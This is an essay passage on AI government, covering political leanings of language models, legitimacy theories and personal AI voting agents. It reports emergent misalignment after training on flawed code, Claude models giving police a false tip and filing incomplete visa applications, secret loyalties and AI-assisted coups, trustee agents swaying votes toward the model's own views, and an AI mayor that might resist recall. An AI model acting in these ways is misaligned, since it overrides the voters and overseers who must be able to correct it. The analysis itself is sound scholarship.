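Forecasts and bail decisions can be checked against later events, but much of what governments do cannot. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

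One likely reason is that models are trained partly on problems whose solutions a program can check. No program can check a twenty-year plan for a declining port, because the plan depends on a forecast, a judgment about how much each goal matters, and a guess about whether the port's unions, shipping firms and residents will go along with it.

This also makes it hard to test the claim that AI finds better policies. Sætra's box passes rigorous tests before anyone relies on it, but the city adopts only one budget a year and never sees how the others would have worked. The bail researchers could estimate similar unseen outcomes only because they had a huge number of cases and judges of varying strictness, whereas a finance ministry has only one economy to study.

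The gap may not last. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they plan to repeat their tests with newer models. Ministers may not be good at open-ended tasks either, because people learn slowly from decisions whose effects are unclear. For now, there is good evidence that AI outperforms officials at narrow, frequent predictions, but little evidence that it does so at long-term planning.

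### What the models prefer

An AI system will still produce an answer if nobody tells it how to weigh income against air quality. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) measured the weights behind such answers. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to act as a minister or central bank governor and rate a proposed policy from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). Each proposal came with forecasts that seven outcomes would each be either higher or lower, which gives 128 possible combinations. He ran each combination a hundred times for each of five kinds of policy.

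With 64,000 answers, he could estimate how far each outcome moved the rating:

| Forecast | Effect on the rating, in points |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Higher inequality | −14.3 |
| Greater risk to financial stability | −12.7 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 |
| Higher growth | +2.9 |

Chupilkin calls this pattern left of centre. He repeated the test for a spending package with four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Unemployment had the largest effect in all four, ranging from 12 points for one Anthropic model to 42 for another.

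The low weight on growth partly reflects the experiment's design. Even the lower growth forecast was half a percentage point above the baseline, so none of the policies shown to the models would have shrunk the economy. "More pollution" and public debt at 90% of GDP also can't be compared in a common unit, and developers have since replaced all of these models. But the experiment does show that a model can have fairly consistent economic priorities that voters didn't choose.

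A Swiss study suggests that such priorities can change with the form of the question. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) first gave 66 language models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates. The models' answers clustered to the left of the average member of parliament and were generally closest to the positions of the Social Democrats and the Greens.

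He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026, using the government's official booklets. One model refused so often that he dropped it from the main analysis. The other eight mostly sided with two parties of the centre and centre-right, Die Mitte and the FDP. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took in the referendums, though with only eight models the study could easily have missed a weak relationship.

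Barmettler favors the explanation that models become more cautious when a proposal is concrete. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals will look more centrist without moving to the right. The votes of two models fit this explanation well. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, approved only 3 of the 48 proposals, and a model from the French company Mistral approved 8. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A government run by either model would change very little, even if its citizens wanted change.

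The language of the question also affected the models' answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the referendums, but the Mistral model did so on only half. GPT-5.4 also matched the popular vote on 47 of the 48. This may reflect memorized results rather than an ability to represent the Swiss public, since its training data probably included news about the votes.

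These findings count against the claim that a system would pursue only the stated standard. A city could write down its weights and instruct the model to follow them. That might remove much of the problem, though neither study tried it. But no list of weights covers every decision, and the model's own leanings would influence the rest. A questionnaire given beforehand would not reliably reveal those leanings, since models that gave left-wing answers on Smartvote often did not take the left-wing side when asked to vote.

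### Does good conduct carry over?

Developers try to train models to behave well in general, but they can only train them on particular examples, and the behavior can carry over poorly to other situations. In Barmettler's study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the referendums when it received a short summary in German, but on only 13% when it received the full booklet. Whatever Google did to keep the model out of politics was much less effective when the model had more to read.

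Training a model on one task can also unintentionally change its behavior on others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model also produced harmful advice on unrelated subjects and, sometimes, statements that AI should enslave humans. A finance ministry training a model on its own files would probably never use such reckless training data, but it might not notice a subtler side effect.

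Problems have also appeared outside the laboratory. In October 2026 Anthropic reported unintended actions by its Claude models during tests and internal use. According to press coverage collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Claude had given Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications through a US government website. Anthropic said it was cutting its internal tests off from the live internet.

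These cases show that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another, though none shows a model secretly pursuing a political goal. An AI system that governed would regularly face new settings, since wars, pandemics and bank runs rarely resemble its training examples.

### Whoever holds the controls

A perfectly obedient system would raise a different problem, because somebody would be giving it orders. Sætra accepts that putting AI in power in a sense also puts its makers in power, and that most of them want to maximise profits. Unlike the magical box, a commercial model has an owner who can retrain it or, as OpenAI did with Victor Miller's chatbot, cut off access.

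A government might instead seize control of the AI systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has always needed help from many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, a leader could replace people who might refuse with systems that obey. Developers or insiders could also give a model a secret loyalty that remains when other institutions adopt it. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover.

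The paper recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful systems among several institutions. No one has carried out an AI-assisted coup, so the risk is inferred from reasoning, but it grows with each official a government replaces with AI.

In a public dispute over control of AI in early 2026, the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) argues that a military cannot reasonably let a private firm hold an off switch for technology it depends on, but also condemns the department for threatening to destroy a company that would not sell on its terms. Citizens could have cause to worry whichever side won such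 a dispute, because a firm could withdraw a service they rely on or a government could remove limits that protect them.

### Politicians also fail

Defenders of AI government can reply that human politicians also mislead voters, make mistakes and serve narrow interests. Sætra observes that people pursue their own interests even in jobs that require them to pursue the public's, and that nobody tests politicians' morals before letting them govern. Robodebt, for example, went on for years under human ministers. So AI should be compared with real governments, and it need not be flawless to make better decisions than they do.

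Innerarity's example supports this reply more than it supports his argument. He says a human would have seen at once that some migrants in the Dutch benefits scandal had made mistakes because they did not know the language well. But in that scandal too, people handled the flagged cases, and human investigators caused some of the harm without the model.

Governments have also long handed power to experts whose work they don't fully understand. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI systems with administrative agencies, which know more than the legislatures that created them and may drift from their purpose or fall under the influence of the industries they regulate. American law deals with this by giving each agency a limited task and a guiding principle, requiring it to state its true reasons, and letting the public comment on new rules. Courts can check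 whether an agency followed these steps even when they cannot judge its science.

Caputo, who writes about regulating AI itself, thinks similar rules could make some delegation to AI safe. He notes that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than human decision-makers. A city can also test a model more thoroughly than it could test a candidate for mayor, by running it through thousands of imaginary budgets, as Chupilkin did with his AI finance ministers, before giving it any authority.

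Politicians, however, have rivals who gain by exposing their mistakes, and they tend to make different mistakes from one another. Innerarity borrows Spinoza's idea that people are unlikely to keep making the same mistake unanimously. If one model drafted the budget, assessed benefits and advised the police, a single flaw could affect all three. Buying models from several companies might help less than a city would expect. On the Smartvote questionnaire, leading models from 19 different families agreed with one another more closely than Swiss politicians agree with members of their own party.

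## Would people have a duty to accept an AI system's decisions?

Even if an AI system wrote better budgets than the city council, the argument from results would still depend on its last premise, that whoever decides best should decide. A resident with a duty to accept the system's decisions would have to pay a parking charge even if she thought it was a mistake, because the system had the right to set it.

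Having a good reason to go along with a decision is different from having a duty to accept it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives the example of the laws against murder in apartheid South Africa. Preventing murder was reason enough to enforce them, but it did not give the regime a right to rule.

### Being right and being in charge

The American philosopher David Estlund thinks it is a mistake to infer that whoever decides best should decide. He calls this the expert/boss fallacy, and in a 2006 debate on Cato Unbound he put his objection this way: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do, but he denies that those people should therefore rule.

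Estlund's opponent in the debate was the economist Bryan Caplan. Estlund argued that reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or college graduates know best, and that such doubt defeats these groups' claim to rule even if they do know best. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a more satisfying answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He also suspected Estlund of arguing in a circle. Estlund's test does depend on whose doubts count as reasonable, and he needs a way to settle this without assuming democracy.

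An AI system might partly escape Estlund's objection because anyone can look up the scores in a forecasting contest. If a system had won for ten years, it would be hard to reasonably doubt that it was the better forecaster, whereas people often disagree about which economists to trust. But no contest could show that the system was better at deciding whether home care should take priority over roads.

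*Authority and Expertise* rejects the same step, but its argument doesn't rely on what people could reasonably accept. It argues that an expert's authority makes up for other people's unreliability, so the authority is justified only if those who obey the expert don't face much the same problem when judging the expert. A resident who cannot judge a budget may also be unable to judge which of three AI systems writes good budgets, or to notice that an update has made one of them worse.

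### Brennan's incompetent jury

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that when a decision is high-stakes and the state imposes it by force, people have a right to competent and reasonable decision-makers who decide in a competent and reasonable way. Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, illustrates this principle with a jury that convicts a defendant because she is Romanian. The verdict has no authority, and there would probably be a retrial. Brennan thinks ignorant voters wrong their fellow citizens in a similar way. He thinks limiting the vote to competent people might be unjust, but less unjust than giving it to everyone.

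Brennan avoids the fallacy Estlund describes because his principle only takes power away from the incompetent and does not determine who should have it instead. If the principle disqualified the city's councillors, the AI system would be no more entitled to rule than before, though it might be one of the few candidates left.

The system would also have to meet Brennan's standard in every case. Practical Ethics notes that a defendant tried by an incompetent jury could still complain even if 99% of juries were competent. Likewise, if a benefits office's system mishandled a claim, the office could not answer the claimant by saying that the system handles most cases well.

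Critics of the jury comparison reply that screening millions of voters would cost far more than screening twelve jurors. Cost matters less for AI, because the city would have only one system to test. But somebody would have to write the test, and a test that rewarded low debt would pass different systems from one that rewarded low poverty.

### An equal say

Thomas Christiano, another American philosopher, bases the authority of democracy on equality. As Rost (2026) summarises his view in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, institutions must treat people as equals in a way they can recognise. Residents will disagree about which budget treats everyone equally, and most will lean towards the one that suits them. But they can all see that each has one vote. Someone who loses the vote on home care still knows that her opinion counted as much as her neighbour's. An AI system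 might give her a fairer budget, but she might have no way of telling that it had treated her as an equal.

Lechterman offers the best reply, arguing that monarchy and oligarchy are objectionable because they place some people above others. An AI ruler would not be a member of society or expect privileges, and people would be politically equal because none of them would hold political power.

This reply works only if no company or minister controls the system. But if nobody controls it, nobody can correct its mistakes either.

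Lechterman also describes a newer argument for democracy, based on self-determination. People could feel alienated from their society if its policies did not come from their own choices, even if those policies served them well. He is unsure how much weight this deserves, since many people might accept some alienation in return for much less injustice. The risk of alienation is a good reason to want a say, but it is less clear that it would entitle a resident to ignore the parking charge.

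### Reasons that people can follow

The philosopher John Danaher is more worried about whether people can understand the decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, he uses "algocracy" broadly, to include systems in which officials still sign the decisions but algorithms organise the information and limit what people can contribute. He argues that legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part and to understand how it works, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

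Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse. Software assigns each new item to whatever shelf has space, so very different products end up side by side. This reduces waste, and the workers know the purpose of the system, but they cannot find anything without its help. He fears that government could come to depend on software in the same way, through a series of changes that each seem sensible.

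He thinks taxpayers must be able to examine and challenge the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just be told that it does so. They don't need to understand every detail. Even this is hard to achieve because companies and agencies keep their programs secret, machine learning produces rules that no programmer wrote, and new programs are built on top of many older ones.

Rost calls a system opaque if people cannot see its reasoning, and incomprehensible if they could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is merely opaque, because its developer claims its workings as a trade secret. A law could end that secrecy, but it could not make an incomprehensible system understandable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when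 sentencing, provided that the scores did not determine the sentence and came with warnings about the program's limitations.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies to Danaher that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to them. Those duties do not seem to bind algorithms as they bind human rulers, but they do bind the officials who put an algorithm in charge, and any real government would have such officials.

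*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) offers a more practical answer. A government that cannot explain each decision can publish stable principles for what the system will and will not do. When a decision has serious consequences, it can send the people affected a short letter in plain language and give them a way to have the decision reconsidered. A language model's explanation of the parking charge might not describe the calculation that produced the charge, but politicians don't always give their real reasons either. A resident most needs the power to get the charge overturned if the stated reasons are bad.

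Stone and Mittelstadt argue that even a perfect explanation would not settle the main question, which is who may hold power. They distinguish this from how power should be used and for what ends. Explanations, accuracy and fairness concern how a system uses its power, so a system could do well on all three without being entitled to any power.

They then consider what could entitle an AI system to have its decisions accepted. Consent is a weak basis, because a defendant cannot choose another court and poor people have the fewest alternatives to any service. Another possible basis is public reason, the idea associated with John Rawls that power needs a justification no reasonable person would reject. But such justifications are too general to settle, for example, how many harmless people a court should jail to prevent one crime.

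Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. Elected bodies would grant the power and set its limits, and experts would handle the technical details. Parliaments already do this with insurance companies, which they license and regulate without setting each customer's premium.

### Nobody to punish

An AI system cannot fear losing an election, feel ashamed or go to prison. Defenders of AI government can reply that these mostly serve to make self-interested people behave. Voters threaten politicians with defeat because politicians want to stay in office. A system without ambitions would need correcting rather than threatening, and a city could replace it without waiting for its term to end. People could also still be held responsible, as Albania's Constitutional Court made clear in the case of Diella.

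But the people responsible have to be able to judge the system's work. Rost divides accountability into being transparent, having to answer questions, and facing sanctions. In existing institutions, one of these can make up for another. If a central bank's published minutes are vague, legislators can still question its governor and later appoint someone else. If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, all three would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to tell good decisions from bad ones. The responsible official might then take the blame for decisions he could not have improved.

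Government would also lose officials who can refuse orders. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on disagreement and resistance among its own officials. The founders of the United States deliberately made power hard to use, and they assumed that human institutions would provide much of the resistance. An obedient AI system would remove that protection. Human officials don't always provide it, though. For example, government lawyers' doubts did not stop Robodebt.

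### What if voters elect an AI system?

In 2022 an artists' collective in Denmark launched the Synthetic Party, led by a chatbot called Leader Lars. The collective based the chatbot on the policies of fringe parties, hoping to represent the 20% of Danes who don't usually vote. The party's human members promised to carry out its platform, but the party did not collect enough signatures to get on the ballot, according to The Jakarta Post's *Make way for the Al-Raj* (2026).

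Suppose instead that the city's residents elect an AI system as mayor, with full control of the budget for four years. It publishes its priorities before the election and beats a human candidate by 55% to 45%. Residents can remove it at any time by majority vote.

The election answers Estlund's question of what makes the system boss. The system's expertise is only the reason people voted for it. Brennan's principle could still disqualify the system if it proved incompetent, just as it would an incompetent human mayor.

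The objection about equal say also becomes much weaker. Stone and Mittelstadt use the philosopher Niko Kolodny's account of how representatives can avoid having too much power over voters. On this account, voters should choose their representatives, hold them to their campaign policies, and be able to contest their decisions. An AI mayor might keep its campaign promises better than most politicians.

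But its developer would have more influence than any voter. If the company updated the model in the second year, the city would in effect have a new mayor nobody had elected. The city could forbid updates until the next election, but then it might be stuck with a known fault. It could also put every major update to a vote, which would be slow but fairer.

A weaker form of the objection about reasons still holds. Voters don't fully understand human candidates either, but a lifetime of dealing with people helps them judge character. That experience is a poor guide to a language model, whose answers to a political questionnaire may not predict how it will vote.

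Rost thinks the most promising answer comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People do not have to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. If an AI mayor were somewhat better than a human one, residents could judge its record by checking the city's debts and how long people wait for home care. They might not be able to judge a vastly more capable system, because it could influence the figures they used.

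The power of recall deals with part of the accountability problem, but it has to work even if the mayor resists. Rost compares such a system with the dictators of ancient Rome. In an emergency, the Romans could give one man full authority for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. The arrangement worked while the dictator belonged to a community that expected him to step down and could punish him if he did not. An AI mayor would have no such ties, so the city would need people who could switch it off and accounts that the system had not prepared. Even with these safeguards, the city might not be able to take power back after years of relying on the system.

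The 45% who voted for the human candidate would have much the same duty to pay the parking charge as they would under a human mayor they had voted against. They had an equal say, and they can try to win next time. This argument would not support electing the system permanently, because residents who are now ten years old would never get a vote. So people could have a duty to accept an AI system's decisions, provided that elections and recalls remain real choices and people can still judge how well it governs.

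### Central banks and courts

Most democracies already accept some important decisions made by unelected officials. A central bank can raise interest rates and add hundreds of euros a month to a family's mortgage payments. Governments delegate this power because politicians are tempted to boost the economy in the short term, even if this raises inflation later.

A central bank has a limited task and usually a public target, such as 2% inflation, so anyone can check whether it has met the target. It publishes the minutes of its meetings, its leaders answer questions from legislators, and politicians choose their successors. Rost adds that legislators can tell whether the answers make sense because they have their own economists. He cites Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, who argues that delegating to an independent agency is legitimate only if the agency has a clear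 and limited mandate, works openly and faces explicit constraints.

Courts have no numerical target, but judges give written reasons, higher courts can overturn their decisions, and legislatures can change most of the laws that judges apply. A judgment may run to 200 pages, but as Rost notes, a patient reader can follow it because judges think much as other people do.

An AI system that set interest rates to meet an inflation target chosen by parliament could satisfy many of these conditions. An AI mayor with control of the whole budget would be much further from meeting them, because no single target covers both home care and roads. Even central banks make some political choices, since higher interest rates hurt borrowers and help savers.

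The limits on a mandate also need to be enforceable. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed EU regulation on the right to strike went beyond what the EU should decide. This was the first time enough parliaments had objected to force the European Commission to review a proposal. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so for lack of political support, and the rules would have let it proceed. A city council that could only ask an AI system to reconsider would be similarly unable to enforce the limits on the system's mandate.

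### What the public says

The 51% of Europeans who supported replacing some politicians with AI were answering a question worded rather favourably towards AI. *European Tech Insights 2021*, from IE University's Center for the Governance of Change, asked how they would feel about having fewer national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm that would use their data "to maximise your interests". It did not ask whether they believed an algorithm would do this. Someone who only wanted a smaller parliament might also have expressed support. The survey offered no "don't know" option, and only 16% were strongly in favour.

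IE University announced the results under a headline that one in two Europeans wanted to "replace national MPs with robots", but the question covered only some seats and did not mention robots.

Support varied widely between countries:

| Country | In favour |
|---|---|
| Spain | 66% |
| Italy | 59% |
| Estonia | 56% |
| Poland | 55% |
| France | 52% |
| Sweden | 47% |
| Germany | 46% |
| Netherlands | 44% |
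| United Kingdom | 31% |

The 51% matches a simple average of these nine figures, in which Estonia counts as much as Germany. Weighting the countries by population would lower it to about 50%. The whole survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, according to NBC Washington. If they were split equally, each country would have about 250 respondents and a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. The results for France and Sweden are therefore too close to 50% to show which side had a majority. More than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 were in favour, while most of those over 55 were against.

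Respondents were less keen on AI for decisions about their own affairs. Only about a third of Europeans would rather have AI than a civil servant decide on their welfare payments or work visa, even though the question began with a statement that AI is often more accurate than people.

An earlier IE University survey found that a quarter of 2,500 adults in seven European countries would rather have AI than politicians guide decisions about running their country (World Economic Forum, 2019). The two surveys asked different questions in different sets of countries, so support did not necessarily double in two years.

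Some of the support may really be support for experts. König cites 2008 data showing that majorities in 19 of 27 EU countries viewed decision-making by experts positively. The Jakarta Post was still using the 51% figure in July 2026, but the respondents answered more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so few would have had today's AI systems in mind.

A new survey would better show whether people would put up with an AI government. Abiri uses the word "legitimacy" for the public's belief that power is rightful, and points out that governments depend on this belief because it makes people more willing to comply and cooperate. But people can be wrong about who deserves their trust. Stone and Mittelstadt note that Enron and Volkswagen both had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. They think such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, which look objective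 and which people stop questioning once they use them every day.

Popularity does not give anyone the right to govern. A general who seizes power has no right to it, even if 80% of the public likes him, and an elected prime minister with a 25% approval rating can stay in office until she loses a vote. If 51% of people support giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm, parliament has a reason to debate the idea, but the algorithm would have no right to a seat unless parliament or the voters gave it one.

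## Could personal AI agents vote in place of elected representatives?

César Hidalgo proposes a system he calls augmented democracy, in which each voter would have a personal AI agent. Each agent would represent only one person, unlike an algorithm with a seat in parliament, which would represent many. A city with 100,000 voters would have a council of 100,000 agents.

Few citizens have the time to vote on every law themselves. In a 2018 TED talk, Hidalgo pointed out that the US House of Representatives had considered more than 6,000 bills in one two-year Congress, and the Senate more than 3,000. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 1,500 hours. In *Augmented Democracy*, his answers to common questions about the talk, Hidalgo writes that Madrid let its residents decide how to spend tens of millions of euros, yet only a few proposals ever received more than a few dozen votes.

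The agent would first learn its owner's views from questionnaires and, if the owner agreed, from their reading habits, purchases or social media. The owner would choose a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace. The algorithm would predict the owner's vote on each bill from the bill's text and the information about the owner. The owner could correct a wrong prediction, and the agent would learn from the correction. Owners could let the agent vote automatically, have it ask before every vote, or choose something in between.

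An agent that always asks its owner before voting is only making recommendations. If it votes without asking, its vote is a default as long as the owner can still change it before the count. If the owner finds out only after the count, the agent has made a decision that the owner can only review later.

Hidalgo proposes unofficial trials with non-binding results, and does not want to replace existing democracies. He thought the technology was far from ready, and complained that Amazon's Alexa could not understand his song requests in Spanish. Language models can now understand such requests.

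In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) goes further and proposes agents whose votes would be binding. Each citizen's agent would process and vote on every legislative proposal, and the citizen would decide how much freedom to give it and when to step in. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer, who serves the client's interests but knows things the client does not. The proposal depends on developers first solving problems such as bias and invented facts. Lavi would also keep a constitution that is hard to change, so that a sudden shift in opinion could not remove basic rights.

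### Predicting Brazilians' choices

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a website called Brazucracia showed volunteers pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro and asked which they preferred. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo used the answers to test whether language models could predict such choices. Their data contained 8,719 choices by 267 participants, covering 67 proposals.

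The researchers randomly split the participants into two halves. They fine-tuned six language models to reproduce the choices of people in the first half from personal details such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The models then predicted the choices of people in the second half from their personal details alone.

Guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Meta's LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was right 70.4% of the time. BERT, an older and simpler model, did no better than guessing.

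The researchers also compared the models with a party-line rule, which assumes that left-wing participants always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. For left-wing participants and Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71% of the time, while every language model was right at least 80% of the time. The language models were more accurate than the rule in 21 of the 24 combinations of model, voter and programme. When both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction, the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

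These were not quite personal agents, because two neighbours with the same age, sex, education and politics would get identical predictions, even if one cared about hospitals and the other about crime. If each agent also had some of its owner's earlier choices, its predictions could reflect such differences. When Gudiño and colleagues added such choices, their estimates of the whole group's views improved further.

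Those group estimates used each proposal's win rate, the share of its pairings that it won. Choices from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained only about 30% of the variation in win rates across the full group. The researchers trained a model on those 13 people and had it predict the choices of about 50 others. Adding these predictions raised the figure to about 75%. When the researchers started with a quarter of the participants, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points. The method therefore helps most when a government has heard from very few people, a shortage that also leads researchers to simulate survey respondents with language models.

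The study is an early result. Its 267 volunteers did not represent Brazil as a whole, and developers have since replaced all the models it used. The models predicted the answers of left-wing and college-educated participants more accurately than those of others, and some models changed many of their answers when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) treats the study as one step and extends the approach to political parties by building agents from the records of Swiss lawmakers.

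In a newer test, *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in Britain helped design their own agents, which used GPT-5 to answer questions about household energy. Each person corrected a description of themselves, tried the agent on a few questions and refined it. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. However, on new questions, some agents chose the same side as their owner every time and others hardly ever did. The sample is too small to give an accuracy rate, but it shows that people can feel well represented by an agent that often gets their views wrong.

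### How accurate agents can reverse a vote

Suppose 52,000 of the city's 100,000 voters support a bill. The agents wrongly record 10% of the supporters as opponents, so the bill loses 5,200 votes. They also record 5% of the 48,000 opponents as supporters, so it gains 2,400. Measured support is 49,200 votes, or 49.2%, and the bill fails, even though the agents recorded 92.4% of votes correctly.

The bill fails because the errors lean one way. If s is true support, a the share of supporters recorded wrongly and b the share of opponents recorded wrongly, then:

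Measured support = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

If both error rates were 7.6%, the agents would be just as accurate overall, but measured support would be 51.7% and the bill would pass. Equal error rates shrink a majority without reversing it, as long as the agents are right more than half the time. Adding voters would not correct for unequal error rates, because errors that favor one side do not average out.

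There is some evidence that agents' errors lean in one direction. Fell asked about slowing electric car charging when little renewable power is available. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides, the agent was the one in favour. The agents wrote about benefits to the electricity grid, while the owners worried about needing the car in a hurry.

Owners could override their agents' wrong votes, but in the example the bill passes only if more than two in seven of the people whose votes were misrecorded do so. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents discuss questions on behalf of their users. Only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion that their agent submitted. If the same share of the city's misrecorded voters corrected their votes, measured support would rise only to 49.4%.

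People might check more carefully if the vote set their taxes, and some of the 91 may have had nothing to correct. But people would want an agent mainly so that they don't have to read every bill, and they will struggle to notice a wrong vote on a bill they haven't read.

A better safeguard would be to ask a random sample of residents to vote for themselves and compare their votes with their agents' votes. About a thousand people would usually be enough to reveal a lean as large as the one in the example. The city could then hold an ordinary vote whenever the result was too close to trust.

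### Delegate or trustee?

Even an agent that predicted its owner perfectly might not be the best representative. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as their constituents would, from trustees, who vote for what they judge to be their constituents' interests. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. But James Madison warned that enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge.

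Hidalgo's agents are delegates. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested agents as both delegates and trustees. They used GPT-4o to invent a hundred American voters, then had four models from OpenAI and Anthropic vote on their behalf. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. When acting as trustees, they scored how good a yes and a no would be for that person in both the short and long term, and a formula combined the scores.

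Suppose the city proposes a higher parking charge to pay for a tram. For one resident, the model scores a yes at 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and a no at 60 and 40. If L is the weight on the long term, the totals are:

Yes: 30(1 − L) + 80L = 30 + 50L

No: 60(1 − L) + 40L = 60 − 20L

The trustee votes yes if L is above 3/7, or about 0.43, so whoever sets L could decide the vote without changing any of the forecasts.

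The researchers chose five subjects on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. Trustee prompts that emphasised the long term generally moved votes closer to the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to almost 100%. But GPT-4o mini's votes moved further from the experts' view on average, mainly because its answers on modified food and tariffs changed with the wording.

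On contested subjects, such as immigration and the minimum wage, the same prompts moved votes towards the model's own position, meaning the answer it gave when nobody described a voter to it:

| Model | Votes matching the model's own position, delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The change was largest for the invented Republicans, whose votes matched the model's position 19% of the time under delegate prompts and 62% under trustee prompts. The figure for Democrats fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. The change was also much larger for voters earning under $50,000 than for those earning over $100,000.

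Fulay and colleagues present this as a trade-off between expertise and bias, but the trustee prompts may simply have pulled every vote towards the model's own view. All four models already agreed with the experts on all five consensus subjects, so that pull would also have moved votes on those subjects towards the experts' view. Separating the two explanations would require testing a model that starts out disagreeing with the experts. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could ask them whether the trustee had served them well.

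A trustee's votes would depend heavily on which model a citizen chose. In Barmettler's Swiss referendum test, the models' own votes matched the public's decision between 60% and 98% of the time, depending on the model.

A citizen could ask their agent to act as a delegate on moral questions and a trustee on technical ones, but people disagree about which questions are technical. Some voters see fluoride in drinking water as a matter of dental health, while others see it as a matter of personal freedom. It would be safer for the agent to vote as a delegate and warn its owner when it expects them to regret the vote, so that they could change their mind.

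### Debate and compromise

Lechterman objects that Hidalgo's proposal neglects public debate, which helps people separate their considered views from impulses and prejudices. A resident might stop putting roads first after hearing a neighbour describe caring for her husband at home. An agent that learned the resident's views before then would still vote for roads.

Hidalgo replies that agents could start debates. A newspaper could report how a "congress of avatars" would vote on gun laws or a wealth tax, and readers could argue about the result. He hopes that if taking part is easier, people will also pay more attention to what their parliament is discussing.

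Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested what people think of being represented by AI. Each of 746 Americans helped divide budgets for AI safety among four priorities in three ways: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for joining in, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. They considered sending an agent about as fair as taking part, although one participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

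People also changed their own preferred budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after joining a discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent. So sending an agent did not stop them from reconsidering, though some of the change may have come from answering the same question twice. The experiment provides little evidence about what people would lose by no longer debating each other, because all the other participants in the discussions were AI agents.

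Politicians also make compromises. If a bill had 30% in favour, 25% against and 45% abstaining, Hidalgo would send it back for rewriting until it had enough support. That could work for one bill, but a budget is harder. Suppose 60% of the city's agents vote for more home care, 60% for lower parking charges and 60% for a new bridge. Each measure passes, but the city cannot pay for all three, and no agent is responsible for the total.

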